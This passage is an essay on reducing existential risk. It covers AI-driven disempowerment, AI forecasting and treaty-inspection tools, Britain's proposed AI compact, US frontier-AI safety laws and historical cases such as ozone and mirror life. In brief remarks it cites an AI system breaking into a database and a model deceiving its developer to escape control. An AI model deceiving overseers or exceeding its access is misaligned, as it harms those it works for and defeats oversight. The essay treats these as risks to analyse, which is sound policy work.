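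If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies and states would no longer depend on people as they do now. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Workers would lose their wages and most of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and if AI systems also ran its police and offices, it would hardly need their cooperation.

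The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would rely for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

In the milder version of the outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, and it fits Ord's definition even if everyone's basic needs are met.

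Aligning each AI system with its operator would not prevent this. A company could ask a perfectly obedient system to replace its staff, and its competitors would then have to do the same. Alignment would not prevent Kasirzadeh's scenario either, since an obedient system will write propaganda for an operator who wants it, and trading systems that each work as intended can still cause a crash together.

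Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for humans to follow. Alignment would still help, because nobody should rely on a delegate that might be pursuing its own goals. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, restricting AI ownership of assets and making democratic procedures faster. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that ignored them would grow richer, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

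*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters especially for Kasirzadeh's scenario, since failing power grids would also shut down data centres. Disempowerment could happen while everything kept running, which would make it harder to notice. But voters would still have real power in the early stages, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether they used it in time.

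### AI forecasters

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people who want to reduce existential risk should speed up the AI applications that would help most. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people understand what is coming. Others would help rival groups reach agreements or, like automated alignment research, address one particular danger. Forethought suggests collecting training data, building tests, making the tools easy to use and persuading companies to provide computing power for them. Chen and colleagues' agents show why tests matter, because they could improve a model only where a benchmark already existed.

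Forecasting is the easiest of these applications to check. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

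The choice of bots mattered greatly, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected that on some of the test's questions, forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. None of the 527 forecasters on the test had reliably beaten that price, and the superforecasters' median was one of only two entries that came close. A bot that copied the price would therefore look about as good as the best humans on those questions. This weakens the evidence from ForecastBench, but the Metaculus result supports the same conclusion.

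Typical Metaculus questions ask about events within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so these results provide little evidence about the long-range and conditional forecasts needed for work on existential risk.

### When a forecast is worth having

An accurate forecast reduces risk only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a stockpile of medical supplies that would prevent $10 billion of harm in an epidemic. The government should buy the stockpile if the chance of an epidemic is above 10%. It currently estimates the chance at 4%, so it doesn't buy the stockpile.

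A better forecaster might show that the chance is 12% in a fifth of years and 2% in the rest. The government would then buy the stockpile in the dangerous years, gaining $200 million each time on average, so the forecasts would be worth $40 million a year. If the forecaster could only separate years with an 8% chance from years with a 2% chance, the government would never buy the stockpile, so the forecasts would be worth nothing however accurate they were. If officials ignored the forecasts half the time, the forecasts would lose half their value.

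Events in Britain in November 2026 suggest that expert assessments can influence a government. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, published the AI Security Institute's letter, called for an international agreement and created a Cabinet committee on AI. But he had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack, probably aided by AI, had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, so nobody can tell how much the letter changed by itself. Forecasters who want to be useful should probably start by asking an official who has a decision to make which number would change that decision.

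### Tools for making agreements

Governments that cannot tell whether others would keep an agreement may refuse it, even if it would benefit all of them. Forethought suggests that AI systems could inspect a country's laboratories or data centres without revealing its other secrets.

Suppose two governments would each gain 4 units if both slowed their AI development. A government that kept the agreement while its rival secretly cheated would lose 6, but if it caught the rival it could withdraw and lose nothing. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will cheat. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, the agreement is worth

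0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × (1 − d) × 6 = 3d − 1

to each of them. They should sign only if d is above one third. Inspectors who caught 20% of cheats would leave the agreement with a value of −0.4, while AI inspectors who caught 50% would raise it to +0.5. Better inspection would probably discourage cheating as well, which would raise the value further.

The same technique is cross-cutting because it could also verify agreements about pathogens or nuclear weapons. It is also risky. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could let one side extort another by making a threat it cannot withdraw, or could permanently commit humanity to a choice it later regrets.

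### Preparing society

Bernardi and colleagues describe another approach, societal adaptation, which reduces the harm an AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent. In the terms used earlier, it reduces vulnerability but not the hazard itself. They divide adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage, and apply these categories to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers.

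A hospital that fears cyberattacks, for example, could avoid some by keeping its ventilators off the internet. It could defend itself by fixing software flaws quickly, and limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping paper records and practising how to work without computers.

Britain's latest Budget provides £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This adds to £200 million from the previous spending review, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. A bill before Parliament would make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

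Some adaptation is cross-cutting, since paper records and spare generators would also be useful after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Repairing software flaws mainly helps against people and AI systems that break into computers. Both kinds of measure suit Kasirzadeh's hypothesis well, because they make a blackout less likely to turn into a collapse. Like refuges, they would do much less against a hostile AI system.

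### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
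- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

So far this is only a proposal. The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a story in Politico, describes obstacles including American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

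The first guardrail, that AI must do what people want, is the hardest because it depends on unfinished alignment research. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Even if governments agreed to this guardrail, developers wouldn't know how to guarantee it. Incident reports and independent checks need no scientific breakthrough, so a compact that covered only those would be less impressive but much easier to enforce.

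Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. A common standard would spare companies from following different rules in every country. But if the negotiations take years, Britain will have neither the agreement nor the law in the meantime.

The compact would be a direct measure, since its purpose is to control AI. If rival governments learned from the talks how to verify each other's promises, they could later use that experience for agreements on other dangers.

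### Short timelines

Many people argue that too little time is left for cross-cutting work. The AI Security Institute's letter gives some support to the premise that time is short. According to ai-monitor's summary, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as they would without help from AI.

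If dangerous AI systems are only a couple of years away, slow measures will come too late. Forethought replies that AI also speeds up safety work, so projects that once needed too much skilled labour become practical. Bringing a protective tool forward by even a few months could mean it arrives before the dangerous systems do.

How much AI helps depends on how much of a project AI can do. Suppose several projects would each take 48 months without AI, and AI does a share a of the work ten times faster. The project then takes

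48 × (1 − a + a/10) months.

The shares in this table are invented.

| Project | Share AI can speed up | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment method with a reliable automatic test | 90% | 9 months |
| Alignment method that people have to check | 50% | 26 months |
| Forecasting system that officials learn to trust | 60% | 22 months |
| Treaty between rival governments | 20% | 39 months |

If dangerous systems arrive in 24 months, only the first alignment method and the forecasting system will be ready of the four projects. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for anything that people must first check or agree to, including some direct work. They favour direct work over diplomacy on average, because most of the time a treaty takes is spent waiting, but a funder can still find cross-cutting projects that are fast enough.

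A treaty that misses its deadline could still reduce the risk from later AI systems, or from nuclear weapons, if humanity survives the first dangerous years.

In 2025, Forethought said that about 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be working on AI tools of this kind, and that the share might eventually exceed half. That seems too high for tools that companies will build anyway. Forethought expects extra effort to bring forward the most profitable applications by only a few weeks or months, but thinks it could bring forward some others by years. Forecasting systems have obvious buyers, since anyone who trades shares would pay for better predictions. AI inspectors for arms treaties have hardly any buyers until a treaty exists, and governments may not sign one until they know the inspectors work. A philanthropist could therefore make more difference by funding a working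 prototype of an AI inspector than by funding another forecasting bot.

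## How research can lead to lower risk

A theory of change sets out the steps from an activity to the result people want from it, with the assumption behind each step. For example, a working AI inspector would lower risk only if governments trusted it, signed a treaty that relied on it and acted when it caught somebody cheating. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide for people planning research projects, asks them to write down the context of the problem, the outputs they aim to produce, the impact they hope for and their assumptions at each stage.

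### Working backwards

It is more revealing to start from the result and ask what would have to happen just before it, because people who start from their current project can nearly always think of some way it might help. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works backwards from the result for someone who tests AI systems for dangerous biological abilities at a leading AI company. The table follows that example, starting with the result.

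| What has to happen | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds an unsafe superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) | Holding back or changing particular systems is enough to prevent it |
| The company delays a system or adds safeguards | Test results can change such a decision |
| The company takes the tester's results seriously | It listens to its own staff more than to outsiders |
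| The results reveal a biological danger | Biological danger worries the company enough to justify a delay |
| The tester runs this evaluation | It adds something useful to what the company already knows |

The post treats the second row as the biggest assumption. A tester who thinks the company would release the system anyway should probably work elsewhere, however good the tests are.

A story this specific will almost certainly not come true in every detail, but other people can criticise each step. It shows only that the work could help, not that it is the best option. For example, talking to relatives about extinction risk could add to public support for a treaty, but persuading a legislator might do far more. A commenter on the post guesses that a person's influence falls by a factor of five to ten with each step away from the decision-makers, so somebody three steps from a president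 would have between 1/125 and 1/1,000 of the president's influence.

### A chain with numbers

Suppose a researcher is looking for a method that would eliminate a 5% existential risk. She has a 30% chance of finding it. If she does, there is a 30% chance that developers adopt it, and then a 30% chance that it works on the systems that matter. There is also a 50% chance that nobody else would have achieved the same thing. The chance that her work makes the difference is

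0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.35%,

so on average she lowers the risk by 1.35% × 5%, or about 0.07 percentage points.

This is a very large effect for one person. If 1,000 researchers each lowered the risk by that much, they would remove 67 points from a risk of only five points. The numbers could be right for one exceptional project, but not for a typical one. The least realistic assumption is probably that success would eliminate the whole risk. If success eliminated only a hundredth of the risk, the project would lower the risk by 0.0007 points.

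The next table shows how the 1.35% changes when she improves one step.

| Change | Chance that her work makes the difference |
|---|---|
| None | 1.35% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it rises from 50% to 60% | 1.62% |
| Any one of the 30% steps rises to 40% | 1.8% |
| She picks a project that nobody else would do (90%, not 50%) | 2.43% |
| She picks a method that developers are likely to want (60%, not 30%) | 2.7% |

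Adding ten percentage points to the chance of success helps most at the steps where that chance is lowest, but the effort required also matters. After a researcher has worked for several years, another year might raise her chance of finding the method by only a few points. A few conversations with developers before she starts could help much more. Suppose developers would never adopt half of the methods she is considering, because they make AI systems too slow, and have a 60% chance of adopting the rest. By asking first, she could avoid the methods they would reject and double the expected value of her work.

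### Fixes that developers adopt

Research can lower risk when people act on it. Developers can adopt a technical fix, governments can respond to evidence, scientists can heed a warning about their own work, and other researchers can switch to more important problems.

The best-known technical fix in AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, in order to give the systems goals too complicated to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to make its language models follow instructions, and it became an important part of ChatGPT.

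Developers adopted the technique readily because it made their products better. But if a fix is profitable, somebody else will probably find it soon. Suppose such a fix has a 90% chance of adoption but only a 10% chance that nobody else would have produced it. With the other steps at 30% each, the chance of making a difference is 0.8%, lower than for the method in the worked example. A philanthropist should therefore look for fixes that are cheap enough for developers to accept but not profitable enough for them to develop on their own.

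### Ozone, asteroids and nuclear winter

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart, and the chlorine this releases destroys ozone. Rowland campaigned for a ban, and the United States prohibited most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was severely depleted every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later agreed to phase them out.

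Negotiators signed the treaty before there was proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole, while the decisive research flights were still under way. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The treaty came 13 years after the original paper and depended on substitutes for CFCs as well as on evidence.

Molina and Rowland clearly influenced the outcome, but other scientists were already studying how chlorine affects ozone and would probably have made the connection within a few years. Their 1974 paper therefore mostly brought action forward. The same is true of much research, so the 50% in the worked chain is a simplification. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over 50 years, a method that eliminates it removes 0.2 percentage points by arriving two years sooner.

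Asteroid research also led to government action, though the benefit was smaller than one might think. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues presented evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. A NASA report in 1992 proposed a systematic search for dangerous objects, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998, NASA set a ten-year goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and reached it a few years late. None of the asteroids of this size that it has found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

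This good news lowered people's estimates of the risk, but it didn't change the path of any asteroid. The survey would have prevented a catastrophe only if it had found an asteroid on a collision course in time to deflect it. Knowing that the danger is small is still useful, because funders can then spend more on other risks.

The influence of nuclear-winter research is much harder to establish. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. The following year, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that land temperatures could fall far below freezing, and Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions with their own models. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the cooling would be milder.

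The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Gorbachev later said that scientists' models of nuclear winter had encouraged him to act. But he also faced a weak economy and an expensive arms race, and he had just dealt with the Chernobyl disaster. A politician's memory of why he made a decision is weak evidence, particularly when the reason reflects well on him. In Washington, the Defense Department argued in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. A researcher who hopes to influence policy should therefore ask which policy an official would choose after accepting the finding.

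### AI safety frameworks

AI safety frameworks went from proposal to law in about two years. In 2023, the organisation now called METR proposed that developers should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published such a policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

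California then turned the practice into law. In July 2025, state senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill SB 53 using recommendations from a working group of AI experts that the governor had convened, according to the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill before the governor signed it.

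New York passed the RAISE Act and then amended it to align with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois followed with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

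| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amendments March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
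| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |

This is a clear success for the researchers who proposed frameworks, but compliance is not yet evidence of lower risk. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law mainly makes frameworks harder to abandon. Each company also chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so it can comply fully with a weak framework. Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply, but that won't show whether compliance prevents catastrophes.

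The laws can also miss important events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Most parts of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or more than $1 billion in property damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI system could therefore break into a database without its developer having to report the break-in.

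GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies. For now, it seems fair to judge the law by the evidence it produces. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents. The most useful evidence would be cases in which a framework made a developer delay a release or fix a fault it would otherwise have ignored.

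### The warning about mirror life

A warning about mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical mirror-image microbes, recently led scientists to change their own work. An earlier warning had little effect: chemists said in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to discuss exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and they chose mirror bacteria (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). John Glass, a biologist who attended, said that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was in the room. The foundation awarded $4 million for work on mirror cells that year (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

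Meanwhile, the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had been investigating catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT, including work on mirror life. Esvelt grew worried and in February 2022 took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a mistake in Esvelt's argument, and none could. Over the next two years, a growing group of scientists tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. One of them, Kate Adamala, had shared the 2019 grant. She became convinced of the danger and stopped her research on mirror cells, according to ZME Science.

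In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several American funders have since said they won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one, and Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

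The warning changed what scientists and funders did, but its effect on risk is less certain. Experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so the abandoned projects might have failed anyway. Some scientists also doubt the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. Others point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already come in both mirror forms, and that immune systems recognise both. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants researchers to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, which can be done without bringing anyone closer to making the bacteria.

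By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder. AI companies would have had to give up revenue and perhaps their lead over competitors, whereas mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Scientists can make mirror molecules for new drugs without making an organism.

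Scientists also agree less about mirror biology where they would have to give up something useful. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make some drugs more efficiently, but Adamala thinks it would also make a mirror organism fairly easy to create. She would stop research at mirror ribosomes, while Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules in China, thinks they are worth developing.

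### Redirecting other researchers

Open Philanthropy's early research mattered because it led Esvelt, then Relman, then dozens of other scientists to study a problem they had overlooked. Drawing scientists to a problem can have more influence than any single technical project, but it depends entirely on other people.

Suppose a researcher spends a year comparing projects. If ten colleagues follow the advice, each moves from a project with a 0.5% chance of making a difference to one with a 1.35% chance. Together the moves add 8.5 percentage points, more than six times what the researcher could have added by doing one of the better projects. But if there is only a 10% chance that the colleagues follow the advice, the expected gain is 0.85 points, less than the 1.35 points from doing one of the better projects, and the researcher should have done that instead. The researcher can easily find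 out which case is closer to the truth by asking a few colleagues beforehand what would persuade them to move.

### The cases people remember

Historical cases make research look more influential than it usually is, because people remember successes. The 1992 warning about mirror life would be even more obscure if the later warning had failed. A researcher who looked only at the ozone and asteroid cases would estimate the chance of influencing governments at close to 100%.

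People also tend to remember events as better than they were. In 1975, geneticists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms, and many people now regard the meeting as a model of scientific self-government. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human", and that the scientists didn't start setting guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

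A better approach would be to start with a complete list of proposals and then see what happened to them. For example, somebody could take every recommendation from biosecurity reports published in 2010 and count how many at least one government had adopted by 2020. The count would include proposals that governments would have adopted anyway, so it would give an upper limit on how often the reports made a difference.

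### How research can raise risk

Research on a danger can teach people how to cause it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that well-meaning scientists create a dangerous organism and a 0.1% chance that terrorists do. A public warning lowers the risk from scientists to 0.2% but doubles the risk from terrorists by drawing attention to the possibility. Total risk falls from about 1.1% to 0.4%, so the warning is worth giving. Publishing more technical detail afterwards could easily do harm, because few well-meaning scientists would be left to dissuade.

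Researchers can sometimes share findings only with people who need to know them. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy also has drawbacks. If the mirror-life group had kept its report secret, outside scientists could not have checked its reasoning.

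Safety research can also make dangerous technology arrive sooner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models easier to control, but it also made them more profitable, which attracted investment in more powerful ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example about growth, that each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. The project in the worked chain lowers risk by about 0.07 points, so it would do more harm than good if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about eight months. Hardly any single project could do that, but a widely used training method might, so its inventors have more reason to consider this before they publish.

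A test for a dangerous ability can increase risk by giving developers false reassurance. Suppose a developer that has no such test takes general precautions with every system, and these prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Once a test is invented, the developer withholds every system that fails and drops the precautions for every system that passes. The test prevents more catastrophes than the precautions did if it detects 60% of the dangerous systems, but fewer if it detects only 40%. Researchers who publish a test should also publish how often it misses known dangers, and developers should keep their general precautions until that figure is very low.

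### Checking progress along the way

People can seldom tell whether research prevented a catastrophe, but they can check whether the earlier steps happened. Direct research usually has more steps that they can check soon. In the worked example, the chance of making a difference rises from 1.35% to 4.5% once the researcher has found the method, and to 15% once developers have adopted it. She might know within two or three years whether both have happened. After the Montreal Protocol, scientists could confirm by measurement that chlorine in the atmosphere was falling.

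A cross-cutting project often starts with similar odds but gives less feedback. Suppose a team wants to lower existential risk by improving governments' long-range forecasting. The forecasts must be accurate, officials must read them and change a decision, the change must outlast the next election, it must improve relations between great powers, and better relations must lower existential risk. If each of these six steps has a 50% chance, the project has a 1.6% chance of success. The team might confirm the first two steps within a few years, but that would raise the chance to only 6%. The later steps take longer, and many other things affect them.

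Some cross-cutting research, such as a pilot factory for resilient foods, is easier to check than some direct research. In alignment research, for example, nobody can check in time the crucial question of whether a method will work on the first system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers who want quick feedback may also drift towards whatever is easiest to measure.

Direct and cross-cutting projects both benefit from deciding in advance what would count as failure. An alignment team could agree to change its approach if no developer has tried its method within a year of publication. A diplomacy programme could agree to stop if, after three years, no serving official has used anything from its meetings.
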